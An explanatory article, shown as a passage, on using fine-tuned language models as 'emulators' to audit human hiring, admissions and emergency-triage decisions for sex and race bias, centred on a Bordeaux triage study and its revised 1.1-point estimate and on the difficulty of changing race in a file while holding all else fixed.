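# Using language models to test hiring, admissions and court decisions for bias

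## What does it mean to audit human decisions with a language model?

An emulator audit is a test for bias in decisions people have already made. The auditor trains a computer model to predict those decisions, shows the model the same file twice with only the person's sex or race changed, and compares the two predictions. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, used the method on the urgency scores that emergency room nurses give patients. They also propose it for hiring and promotion, university admissions and grading, and pretrial release and sentencing.

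Suppose a woman applies to a logistics firm to be a shift supervisor, and the firm rejects her without an interview. The firm has kept several thousand earlier applications, each with a CV, a cover letter and the recruiters' decision. An auditor trains a model on those files until it predicts fairly well which applications outside the training set the recruiters put forward. The auditor then gives the model the woman's file, and it predicts a rejection. When the auditor gives it a copy of the file with a man's first name, "he" wherever a referee wrote "she", and "male" in the box for sex, the model predicts an interview.

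One changed prediction is weak evidence, because the model makes mistakes and a trivial difference can change the prediction for a borderline application. But the auditor can repeat the test on thousands of applications. If the male version gets the better prediction much more often than the female version does, there is some reason to suspect that the recruiters held women to a higher standard. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the model reproduces the recruiters' decisions and on whether the two versions of each application differ only in sex.

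Sex is here the protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids or limits different treatment. The model that predicts the recruiters' decisions is the emulator. The two versions of the file form a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions that are meant to differ only in the protected attribute. ("Meant to", because a first name also hints at age and class, and a CV that mentions a pregnancy makes little sense under a man's name.)

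The emulator in such an audit is a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. Given the beginning of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. A general model has no information about the recruiters at one logistics firm, so the auditor fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The auditor writes out each past application as a single text, with the form fields first, then the letter, and the recorded decision last. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the recorded decision. Specifically, it minimises the sum of −log p(*d* | *x*) over all the files, where *x* is a file and *d* the decision on record. The penalty for a file is zero if the model gave the recorded decision a probability of 1, and it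 grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

That formula rewards a model for predicting the recruiters' decisions, whether or not those decisions were good or fair. If the recruiters marked women down, a model that does the same will predict their decisions better, so training pushes it that way. Developers of hiring software usually see this as the main drawback of learning from past decisions. Guerra-Adames and colleagues want to use it to audit decisions, and call such models "bias mirrors". Their approach also spares the auditor the difficult task of establishing which applicants deserved an interview, since the test only measures whether the prediction changes when the applicant's sex is changed.

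### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a firm refuses to hire someone because of her race. In American employment law, the attribute need only be one motivating factor among several (U.S. Code, *§ 2000e–2*). Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) gives the example of a selection test that predicts job performance poorly and leads to proportionately fewer job offers for a disadvantaged racial group.

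The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) makes much the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination based on sex. In the United States, the disparate impact rule is disputed. In a June 2026 opinion, which Morenoff (2026) discusses, the Justice Department concluded that the rule needs changes to comply with the Constitution.

Changing the sex in a file can detect only disparate treatment. Suppose the logistics firm's recruiters mark down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and more women than men have such gaps. The male copy of a woman's file still contains the gap, so the emulator still predicts a rejection and the audit finds nothing, although the rule may be keeping women out for no good reason. Proxies cause a similar problem. These are features, such as a school, a postcode or a dialect, that reveal a protected attribute without naming it. If the recruiters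 react to a proxy that the auditor leaves unchanged, the audit will miss that reaction.

### Four ways to look for bias

To measure disparate treatment, we need to know what would have happened to a person had he or she belonged to another group, which the National Research Council describes as a counterfactual question. Nobody can observe this outcome, since a woman who applied for a job, for example, applied only as a woman. The four methods below use different substitutes for the missing outcome.

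| Method | What the auditor compares | Whose decisions | About whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing group outcomes | Success rates of women and men | Real deciders | Real applicants |
| Regression on past records | Outcomes of women and men with similar recorded characteristics | Real deciders | Real applicants |
| Correspondence experiment | Replies to matched applications under different names | Real deciders | Fictitious applicants |
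| Emulator audit | Predictions for the two versions of one file | An emulator | Real applicants, each with an altered double |

Comparing group outcomes takes the least work. If the logistics firm interviewed 30% of the men who applied and 20% of the women, an auditor can measure that gap directly from real decisions, without a model or an experiment. But the gap alone doesn't show its cause. The National Research Council points out that a difference in outcomes may come from current discrimination, the lingering effects of past exclusion, something else, or a mixture. At the logistics firm, for example, the men may have had more warehouse experience.

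Regression is the standard attempt to sort this out. The researcher takes the past records and fits an equation such as

*Y* = *b*₀ + *bX* + *gS* + *u*

where *Y* is the outcome, *X* the recorded characteristics (education, years of experience and so on), *S* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and *u* stands for everything else. The number *g* is the gap that remains between women and men once the equation has allowed for *X*. It is tempting to call *g* discrimination, and the National Research Council warns against it: *g* is a catch-all that also contains the effect of every relevant factor missing from the data. Its report cites a study by Francine Blau and Andrea Beller of the pay of Black and White men in 1971. For men with 10 to 19 years of potential experience, the gap in the logarithm of earnings was 0.452. Recorded characteristics accounted for 0.209 of that and left 0.243 unexplained,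 and the calculation cannot show how much of the 0.243 was discrimination.

In *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, the economists Bertrand and Duflo (2015) describe how a statistical analysis can make an employer who never considered race or sex appear to discriminate. The employer sees information that is missing from the researcher's data, and if what is missing is more common in one group, the equation attributes its effect to group membership. They call it "a hopeless task" to make sure that the researcher observes everything the decision-maker observed. Adding more variables can even make the estimate worse, because some of them are themselves products of discrimination. If a group had no access to good schools, an equation that adjusts for schooling hides part of that harm.

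A correspondence experiment avoids this problem because the researchers write the applications. They send real employers matched fictitious applications that differ in a signal such as the name, and count the replies. Having written both résumés, they know that the two match in everything else the employer can see. Bertrand and Duflo prefer this to the older practice of sending matched pairs of actors, who inevitably differ in small ways and know what the study is about. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

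Of the four methods, this one gives the cleanest evidence about human decision-makers, and its results should carry more weight than an emulator's predictions where an auditor can run such an experiment. But it works only where the decision-maker judges applicants on paper alone, and it usually measures outcomes only up to the callback. An auditor can't send an invented defendant to a sentencing judge. A new experiment also can't establish why the logistics firm turned down a particular group of women last year.

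### Why use an emulator?

*Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), the triage researchers' first paper on the method, describes it as based on this kind of testing, which researchers commonly use to detect bias in hiring. When the method is applied to hiring, the matched applications go to a model of the employer, so no recruiter spends time on people who do not exist. The files are real apart from the edit, so they are as varied as real applications.

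An emulator can also process free text. Before a regression can use a cover letter or nurse's note, someone has to convert it into columns of numbers, and whatever doesn't fit a column is lost. A language model takes the text as written, so the auditor can analyse more of what the recruiter saw. Statistically, though, an emulator is closely related to a regression. Both fit past decisions to past records, and both miss whatever the decision-maker noticed but nobody wrote down. In triage, Guerra-Adames and colleagues mention tone of voice, visible distress and general demeanour. In hiring, it might be a phone call from a former colleague.

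A language model can also help audit more records than most organisations could read by hand. The triage researchers had more than 140,000 admissions from one French hospital, trained their emulator on half of them and ran the swap on the other half. (An auditor who wanted to cover every file could train a second emulator with the halves exchanged.) The difficulty of reading so many records was part of the motive for an earlier proposal, Stanford HAI's *A New Direction for Machine Learning in Criminal Law* (2021), a policy brief by Kristen Bell and three co-authors. They wanted to use machine learning to study decisions that courts and parole boards had already made, rather than to assess the people being judged. They thought this feasible where people exercise discretion, records describe the factors behind each decision, and software can analyse those records. The same conditions apply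 to an emulator audit, and many employers would not have records that describe the factors behind their decisions.

It is difficult to find out from people why they decided as they did. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes human decisions as "frequently opaque to outsiders" and says they may not be much clearer to insiders. A recruiter may not know what tipped the balance, and cannot read the same application a second time as if it were new. An emulator can process both versions of an application with no memory of the other. The 2019 paper argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm takes part in the decision. Emulator audits try to gain some of this advantage where no algorithm was involved, but they examine the emulator rather than the person who made the decision.

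### Auditing people and auditing a model

Researchers often run the same swap to test the model itself. This is called a model audit, and it applies to models that make decisions or advise on them. If an employer uses a language model to rank applicants, it matters to those applicants whether the ranking changes with their sex, regardless of what the employer's recruiters used to do. Model audits are easy to confuse with emulator audits, which use a model to study people's decisions, because the two produce results that look alike.

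In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight language models for a hiring recommendation on a scale from 1 to 5. The models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above the White ones.

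The result does not show that the district's recruiters favour women and minority candidates. As far as the researchers know, the district used no algorithm, and they did not train the models on its hiring decisions. When they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia, the one model they retested showed similar disparities. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, suggests that the models' preference comes from post-training, the later stage of development in which companies adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct bias. If that is right, the result reflects choices at the companies that built the models, and the ratings would have been the same whether the district's recruiters favoured men, women or neither.

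Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same paired résumés to fourteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, while Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, favored applicants with Black-sounding names by 3.01 points. The job postings were the same throughout, so differences between employers cannot explain the disagreement. Even as findings about models, such figures may hold only for the set-up that produced them. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports an audit of five models in which no demographic difference remained significant after statistical correction and the largest effect came from a candidate's position in the list.

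Gaebler and colleagues would have needed to fine-tune a model on the district's own past decisions to begin studying its recruiters, and even that would not have been enough. Suppose the logistics firm trains a model on its recruiters' decisions and then uses it to screen new applicants. An auditor who swaps the sex in those applicants' files and finds that the model's output changes has measured how the screening tool treats them. To use the same result as evidence against the recruiters, the auditor must also assume that the model reacts to sex because the recruiters did. The model might instead have kept a bias from its general training or exaggerated a faint pattern in the records. The triage researchers accept this limit for their own study, which they say "does not directly observe or measure bedside clinician behavior", and they offer its results as hypotheses for others to test on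 clinicians.

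## How does the method work, and what did its first large trial find?

Emergency departments treat patients in order of urgency rather than arrival. A triage nurse records each patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history, then scores the urgency of the case. Bordeaux University Hospital uses a scale from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (least urgent).

In 2024, Avalos-Fernandez, Cohen and colleagues in Bordeaux proposed using a language model to look for bias in these scores. In *Detecting Human Bias in Emergency Triage Using LLMs*, they expected that a model trained on enough records would reproduce the nurses' decisions along with any biases behind them. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues published the first large trial in November 2025, in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*. They reported that a patient presented as female was about 2.1% more likely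 to get a less urgent score than the same patient presented as male. They have since revised the paper, lowering the estimate to 1.1% and making much weaker claims about it.

### Training a model to score like a nurse

The researchers started with 464,989 adult visits between 2013 and 2021. They dropped files with important data missing and all visits before January 2016, because the hospital had only recently changed its triage scale. They also dropped files that would make no sense with the patient's sex changed, which they identified by the type of complaint or by searching the notes for 33 French words and word stems, such as *grossesse* (pregnancy) and *prostat*. They removed visits at triage level 1, partly because these were rare and partly because a life-threatening case leaves little room for bias. They split the remaining 144,888 visits at random into two halves of 72,444, one for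 training and one for testing.

The researchers chose Mistral NeMo 12B, an openly available model with 12 billion adjustable numbers, as the emulator. They turned each file into a single text and asked the model, in French, for a score from 2 to 5 and nothing else. Adjusting all 12 billion numbers would have taken a lot of computing power, so they used low-rank adaptation. This method leaves each large table of numbers *W* in the model unchanged and adds a trained correction, giving *W* + *cBA*. Here *B* has only 16 columns, *A* has only 16 rows, and *c* is a constant. The whole project ran on one server with four graphics processors, which is encouraging for organisations that can't send confidential files to an outside company.

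To measure how well the emulator reproduced the nurses' scores, the researchers used quadratically weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human triage experts:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of files that the nurse scored *i* and the model scored *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if the model assigned the same mix of scores at random. Because the weights are squares, a difference of two levels counts four times as much as a difference of one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and random scoring gives 0.

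Mistral NeMo reached 0.718, which means its total squared error was about 28% of what random scoring would produce. Given how the Bordeaux nurses spread their scores, random scoring would have an average squared error of about 1.4, so Mistral NeMo's was about 0.4. It missed the nurse's exact score in roughly a third of files, and because the average error was so low, nearly all of those misses must have been by a single level.

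This is a respectable result, but the audit is meant to detect a much smaller effect, a one-level shift in about one file in a hundred. The emulator's ordinary mistakes are about thirty times as common. They don't necessarily ruin the test, because a mistake that affects both versions of a file equally drops out of the comparison. But the result depends on how the emulator behaves on borderline cases, where a small change in wording can change the prediction.

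A larger model did not help. MedGemma 27B, a medical model more than twice the size, scored 0.715, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.712. A much simpler method based on word counts scored 0.501. Scores may have levelled off because the files lack part of what the nurse saw and heard, but the same thing would happen if nurses scored similar patients differently.

### Changing the patient's sex

Changing the patient's sex in an English form might mean editing one box and a few pronouns, but French also marks gender on nouns, adjectives and participles, so a triage note can reveal the patient's sex many times. The researchers had a second model, Mistral Small 24B, rewrite the notes, using a few examples they had prepared by hand. They told it to change every reference to the patient's sex, leave the clinical content alone and not correct spelling mistakes.

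Two annotators then independently labelled 500 of the rewritten Bordeaux files as correct, incomplete or failed, where "failed" meant that the model had changed or invented clinical information. They agreed on 494 of the files, and neither labelled any as failed.

The 494 counts the files on which the annotators agreed. It is not a success rate, because they could agree that a rewrite was incomplete, a category that included missed pronouns and some altered medical details. The absence of failures is more informative. If 0.6% of all rewrites had been failures, a random sample of 500 would still have contained none about one time in twenty, so a failure rate much above 0.6% is unlikely. Even a 0.6% rate would mean about 430 failures in the test half, which is not negligible compared with an effect of about 800 files, though the failures would have to lean heavily in one direction to explain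 that effect.

### What happened to the scores

With both versions of each file in hand, the researchers ran the emulator on each and compared the two scores. Write *s*(*x*) for the score the emulator predicts for the original file, *s*(*x*′) for the score it predicts for the rewritten one, and *n* for the number of pairs. Then:

flip rate = (pairs with *s*(*x*′) ≠ *s*(*x*)) / *n*

directional skew = (pairs with *s*(*x*′) > *s*(*x*) − pairs with *s*(*x*′) < *s*(*x*)) / *n*

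Suppose that among 100 pairs, the rewritten version gets a less urgent score five times and a more urgent score three times. The flip rate is 8%, the share of pairs in which the edit changed the score in either direction. The skew is the difference between the two directions, 2 percentage points, and only the skew shows whether the edit moves scores more often in one direction.

The researchers calculated the skew separately for men's files rewritten as women's and for women's files rewritten as men's. They also trained a new emulator and repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

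| | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 72,444 | 38,216 |
| Flip rate | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Men's files rewritten as women's: less urgent / more urgent | 4.9% / 3.6% | 14.8% / 12.8% |
| Skew against the female version | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Women's files rewritten as men's: more urgent / less urgent | 4.6% / 3.8% | 15.7% / 13.2% |
| Skew against the female version | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |

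(The main results table in the first version attaches the four Bordeaux percentages to the wrong rows. The paper's own counts for each triage level show where they belong.)

In Bordeaux, the two versions received different scores in about 6,100 pairs. The female version was rated less urgent in roughly 3,450 of them and the male version in roughly 2,650, a split of 57 to 43. With this many pairs, a split that uneven would be almost impossible if both directions were equally likely. The scores therefore differ systematically between the two versions, but most of the changes cancel out, leaving about 800 more pairs in which the female version was rated less urgent.

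The Boston results point the same way but are harder to interpret. More than a quarter of the pairs changed score, but those changes split only about 54 to 46. Among patients the emulator had placed at level 1, the most critical, changing the sex moved 25.9% of the men and 26.1% of the women to a less urgent level. This is probably not a response to sex, because the effect was nearly the same in both directions. More likely, many of the emulator's level 1 predictions were uncertain, and almost any change to the input moved them back towards the middle of the scale.

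The Boston data also contained a different kind of text. The emulator used the triage nurse's own notes in Bordeaux, but for Boston the researchers gave it discharge summaries, cut down to the information a nurse would have had when the patient arrived. These summaries were written after the triage decision, so the emulator was predicting the nurse's score from text the nurse had never read.

A high flip rate is a poor guide to the direction of a model's bias, as an audit using records from the same Boston hospital shows. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five general models 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions. It set 5% in advance as the flip rate above which variation would count as more than chance, and all five models exceeded it, with rates from 9.9% to 43.8%. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate and leaned slightly against the male versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female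 version the less urgent score about 2.15 times as often as the male one. The same ratio is about 1.3 for the Bordeaux emulator and 1.2 for the Boston one.

Young and Matthews also reran the same cases unchanged and found that the answer changed 0.4% of the time. A similar rerun would show how much of the 28.2% in Boston came from randomness in the emulator's output. Measuring how much came from the rewriting itself would require a placebo edit, which rewords the case without changing the patient's sex.

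### Why 2.1 points became 1.1

The first version's headline figure, 2.1, was the sum of the two Bordeaux skews, 1.3 and 0.8. The researchers assumed that women made half of France's 20.9 million emergency visits, applied the 2.1 rate to those visits, and got about 220,000 additional "undertriage assignments" a year. They applied the same rate to American visits and got 1.63 million.

The two skews measure the same thing on different patients, so they should not be added. Every pair contains a male and a female version, whichever was the original. A pair counts as +1 if the female version gets the less urgent score, −1 if the male version does, and 0 if the scores match. The average is 1.3 per hundred for the men's files and 0.8 per hundred for the women's, so the average over all patients must lie between the two.

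Adding the two skews together is a mistake. If the emulator gave the female version a less urgent score in every pair, each skew would be 100 points. Their sum would imply that the female version was 200 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent score, which is impossible.

In the revised version the researchers take the average, weighted by the number of files of each kind:

(40,082 × 1.3 + 32,362 × 0.8) / 72,444 = 77,996 / 72,444 ≈ 1.1 points

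The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 1.3. The same correction lowers the Boston figure from 4.4 points to 2.2, with an interval from 1.7 to 2.7. The French projection falls to about 110,000 cases a year.

One number in the paper's first version should already have raised doubts. The average difference in score between the female and male versions in Bordeaux was 0.011 of a level. If the female version had been rated less urgent in a net 2.1% of pairs, and nearly every change was by one level, the average should have been close to 0.021.

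Even the smaller projection deserves caution, because it applies one hospital's result to all of France and includes the kinds of visits that the researchers had filtered out. It is also a net figure, after subtracting the cases in which the female version was rated more urgent. Since it is meant to count women, there is a case for using only the women's files, where the skew was 0.8 points, which would give about 84,000. All of these figures come from the emulator, so none is a count of women whom a nurse sent to the wrong place in the queue.

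The original figure is still in circulation. Young and Matthews cite 2.1% in their summary of earlier research.

### Does the skew come from the nurses?

The skew of 1.1 points has a narrow interval, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which patients ended up in the test half. The researchers got the interval by redrawing the pairs at random 1,000 times and recalculating the result each time. This procedure can't detect bias from the emulator or the rewriting, because that bias would be present in every redraw. The researchers have four other pieces of evidence about where the skew came from.

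The researchers compared the emulator with a smaller model trained from scratch on the Bordeaux files alone. The smaller model had never processed general text, so it could not have picked up stereotypes from the internet, but it was still biased against the female versions. Combining the published figures for the two directions gives a skew of roughly 0.7 points, compared with about 1.1 for Mistral NeMo. This is probably the best evidence that most of the skew comes from the hospital's records. It isn't conclusive, because the smaller model was less accurate (a kappa of 0.634) and both models were tested on rewrites by the same third model. Any systematic quirk in those rewrites would have affected both results.

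The researchers also tried changing only part of each file, with odd results. When they changed only the wording of the notes, predictions became more urgent on balance by 10 to 12 points, whether the patient was changed to a man or to a woman. When they changed only the box for sex, predictions became less urgent by 3.8 points, again in both directions. They concluded in the first version of the paper that the box and the wording influence predictions in opposite ways.

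A simpler reading is that each change in score is the sum of a sex effect, which switches sign when the edit is reversed, and an editing effect, which does not. In the main Bordeaux test, the two directions gave +1.3 and −0.8, so the sex effect was half the difference, about 1.05 points, and the editing effect was half the sum, 0.25 points. When only the box was changed, both directions gave +3.8, so the sex effect was zero. When only the wording was changed, the editing effect was about 11 points and the sex effect at most about 1. Presumably the partly altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data, and the emulator reacted to that. In the revised version, the researchers come closer to this view, saying that the asymmetry appears mainly when the box and wording change together.

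For the third piece of evidence, which is new in the revised version, the researchers removed the sex markers from the files and retrained the emulator on what was left. The gap between the sexes disappeared. They take this as a sign that the gap depends on explicit markers such as pronouns and the box for sex. That seems right about the emulator, but the result is unsurprising because the two versions of a file are almost the same text once the markers are gone. In the Boston model audit, hiding names, ages and sex cut one model's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as on a repeat run. The result also can't show what a nurse would have done with a file that omitted the patient's sex, because she sees the patient in person.

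The last argument concerns the nurses. In an earlier paper, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that the gap was larger when the nurse was a woman and when the patient reported more pain, and smaller when the nurse had more experience. In the revised version of the large trial, they report that the pattern varies with whether the nurse and patient are the same sex. They argue that this variation suggests the model has captured stable features of the data rather than random artefacts.

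The argument works against random artefacts, but the narrow interval had already made those unlikely. A systematic artefact is the more serious concern, and it could easily differ between nurses. Female nurses might write longer notes with more gendered words. The rewriting model would then change more words in their files, and any side effect of the rewriting would grow with the number of changes. Or male nurses might see a different mix of patients, with fewer borderline cases. In either case, the skew would vary with the nurse's sex even if no nurse had ever treated a man and a woman differently.

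The sample size also limits how small a difference the trial could detect. Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues counted 273,151 Bordeaux visits and found that female nurses handled 80% of them. If the same share holds in the test half, male nurses scored about 14,500 of its patients. With a flip rate of 8.4%, the margin of error is about 0.5 points either way, both for the skew among those patients and for the difference between male and female nurses. A half-point gap between the two groups could therefore be due to chance, even though it would be nearly half of the whole effect.

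*How nurse gender influences patient priority assignments in US emergency departments* (Vigil, Coulombe and colleagues, 2017) gives the argument some support from outside the project. It analysed the records of 129,991 patients in hospitals for American veterans, without using a language model. Men who reported more pain got more urgent scores from female nurses and less urgent scores from male nurses. The nurse's sex made no difference to the scores of female patients. If Bordeaux nurses behave in the same way, men in pain gain an advantage over women when the nurse is female, as the emulator's predictions suggested. However, 92% of the veterans were men, so the finding about women rests on roughly 10,000 patients.

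A better test would be to run placebo edits separately on the files of male and female nurses. If those edits affected the results for both groups equally but changing the nurse's sex did not, writing style would be a much less convincing explanation.

In their own regression, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues in Bordeaux adjusted for the patient's age and the nurse's sex, and found that the difference between men and women reversed along the scale. At the urgent end, women got less urgent scores than men, with about 1.2 times men's odds of getting a 3 rather than a 2. At the mild end, men got the less urgent scores, with 1.2 times women's odds of getting a 5 rather than a 4. (They also tested whether the effect of the patient's sex depended on the nurse's sex, but don't report the result.) The emulator shows a similar reversal. Among files it had placed at level 5, rewriting a man as a woman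 raised the urgency in 12.7% of cases, and rewriting a woman as a man did so in 9.0%.

The emulator has therefore learned a pattern that exists in the records, but it is less clear whether that pattern is bias. The regression did not adjust for patients' medical conditions, and Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues warned that nobody could infer mistaken triage from it. Women and men arrive with different illnesses, and the records may not capture all of the difference. An emulator that uses sex to infer the missing information would also produce a skew. This problem affects emulator audits in any field.

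### From "compelling evidence" to a feasibility study

The researchers' interpretation changed more than the number did. In the first version they reported "compelling evidence that such disparities are embedded in current clinical practice". They said hospitals could use the method immediately, and they treated the biases as established, leaving open only how quickly to eliminate them. Now they call the work a "methodological feasibility study" and the effects "small and documentation-level". They say that showing nurses really undertriage women would require validation based on clinicians' judgement.

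Some of the rewording is subtle. Guerra-Adames and colleagues originally wrote that they held "all other clinical factors" constant, and in the revision they changed this to "documented clinical content", which is more accurate. They had listed several of the limits from the start, including the cues missing from the files and the possibility that the model amplifies or distorts the nurses' biases, but only the revised conclusions reflect those limits.

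The revision is the better guide to what the trial established. A language model trained on one hospital's triage records gives slightly less urgent scores to files presented as female, and a second model trained on records from another country does the same. These results give hospitals a reason to investigate. Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues describe more direct evidence about people, from an experiment in which participants assessed a standard case of chest pain with different images of the patient. The female and Black patients were less likely to receive prompt care. Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues also describe the wider research on sex and triage as inconsistent, with some studies finding no difference in urgency for elderly or severely ill patients.

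In the revised version, Guerra-Adames and colleagues still propose using the method in hiring, admissions and justice, although the summary now refers only to bias audits "in other domains". They describe the method as "domain-agnostic" because, they argue, nothing in it is specific to medicine.

The method has two conditions. The first is access to the information the decision was based on, whether form fields, free text or both. The Bordeaux trial came fairly close to meeting this condition, because the nurse who gave the score also wrote the note. A recruiter who decides after an interview, or a judge who has listened to a defendant for an hour, may record much less of what influenced the decision.

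The second condition is a well-specified way to change the protected attribute. To change the patient's sex in a French triage note, the researchers changed one box and applied a set of grammatical rules, but they still had to discard every file that mentioned a pregnancy or a prostate. They did not try to change race, which has no such grammatical rules.

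## Can sex or race be changed in a file while all else stays the same?

An auditor can often change the sex in a file while keeping almost everything else the same. Brothers and sisters usually grow up in the same house on the same family income, so most of a woman's file would still make sense if it belonged to a man. Race is harder to change this way because, in the United States, it is correlated with where people live, which schools they attend and what their parents earn. An auditor who changes only the name in a file leaves those details as they were.

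### What would the auditor have to edit?

To change the logistics firm's applicant from a woman to a man, an auditor has to edit more than the first name, pronouns and sex in her file. If she captained a women's football team, the auditor can make it a men's team, but a recruiter may think more highly of the men's league. If she took a year of maternity leave, the auditor can call it parental leave, but few men take that much. Leaving the year as an unexplained gap would be worse.

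Changing an applicant's race in a file would mean checking her surname, address, university and languages for signs of it. Suppose her only experience of managing a budget was as treasurer of a society for Black engineers. Deleting the society would remove that experience. Replacing it with a general engineering society would keep the experience, but the new society may be larger or better known.

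Police reports often don't mention a person's race. For *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) collected reports from across the United States to test software that hides race from prosecutors. Of 1,067 longer narratives, 97.8% contained a name and 97.8% a location, but only 25.5% mentioned anyone's race or ethnicity. An auditor who searched for racial terms would find nothing to change in about three quarters of them. Officers who do record race may write "B/M" for a Black male, and the word "black" may describe a car. Walia and colleagues also list less obvious cues to race, including clothes, religious practices, jobs, vehicles, pets and brands.

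A model can also react to dialect, even when the name and the box for race reveal nothing. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave twelve language models texts in African American English and in standard American English. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts did not mention race, but the models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder cases, chose the death penalty for them more often. The newest of those models was GPT-4, so the result may not hold for current ones.

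Leaving the dialect alone therefore keeps a cue to race in the file, but translating it changes the evidence. Walia and colleagues think prosecutors should probably see a victim's words as the victim spoke them. In an application essay, translation would also change how well the applicant seems to write.

### One essay, edited three ways

Life stories are the hardest of all to edit. Here is an invented admissions essay by an applicant called Linh Tran:

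> My parents left Da Nang when I was four. At ten I was interpreting for my mother at the clinic, and by fourteen I was doing it for half our street. I kept a folder of the forms people got wrong, and the clinic now hands out copies. When boys on the school bus pulled their eyes at my brother, I collected stories from eleven other families and took them to the school board, which rewrote its complaints procedure.

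Suppose the auditor wants a White version of the file. The simplest edit is to change the name to Emily Clark and leave the essay as it is. Readers will still conclude from the essay that the applicant's family is Vietnamese, and they may wonder whether it belongs to another applicant.

The second, more ambitious edit turns Linh Tran into Zofia Nowak, whose parents left Gdańsk. Much of her story remains plausible, because a Polish girl could also have interpreted at a clinic and kept the folder. But the episode with the boys on the bus no longer makes sense. If the auditor cuts it, the applicant loses her best evidence that she can organise people. If the boys mock her brother's accent instead, she keeps the achievement, but an admissions officer may think she had less to overcome. The edit also changes her national origin, which is itself a protected attribute.

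In the third version she is Emily Clark again, and her parents have always lived in Ohio. The essay no longer contains any sign that she is Asian, but she also has nothing to interpret, so most of what made the application impressive is gone.

The auditor could drop essays like this one, as the triage researchers dropped files that mentioned a pregnancy. That would leave the essays in which race matters least, so the audit could miss the reactions it was meant to find.

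### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

Perhaps a more skilled editor could fix Linh's essay, or perhaps the instruction itself makes no sense. Statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars have argued about this for decades, partly because courts use the same idea. An American court, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), said the central question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have done the same to an otherwise identical worker of another race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) similarly describes the usual test as changing a person's race and nothing else.

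Many statisticians objected that nobody can make such a change. In their framework, a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle do to a person, such as giving them a drug. Race is also in place from birth, so schooling, work and income all come after it. Holding those constant removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, dealt with both problems by studying the decision-maker's perception. In a hiring study, the question becomes what the recruiter would have done had he believed the applicant was White. An experimenter can change that belief. The belief also begins at a definite moment, when the recruiter first learns or guesses the applicant's race, so the applicant's schooling and work history come before it and can stay fixed. This approach leaves out any effect of race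 on the applicant's life before that moment, which is reasonable if the aim is to hold one recruiter responsible for one decision.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this fixes the wrong problem. (The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper.) In Kohler-Hausmann's view, race is a set of social meanings and practices that grew out of slavery, segregation and immigration law, and skin colour and names are only signs of it. If so, a researcher can't change an applicant's race while holding their credentials constant, because race affects what the credentials mean.

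If a Black and a White applicant both list a high school diploma, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school, since many American cities have given Black neighbourhoods worse schools. A researcher could list the same well-known, mostly White school for both, but the employer may make other assumptions about how the Black applicant got in. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that "there is no race-neutral way of proffering credentials".

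Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, take the argument to perception itself. They start from the standard formula for the average effect of perceived race on, say, a prosecutor's decisions to charge:

E[*Y*(*D* = *b*, *X* = *x*) − *Y*(*D* = *w*, *X* = *x*)]

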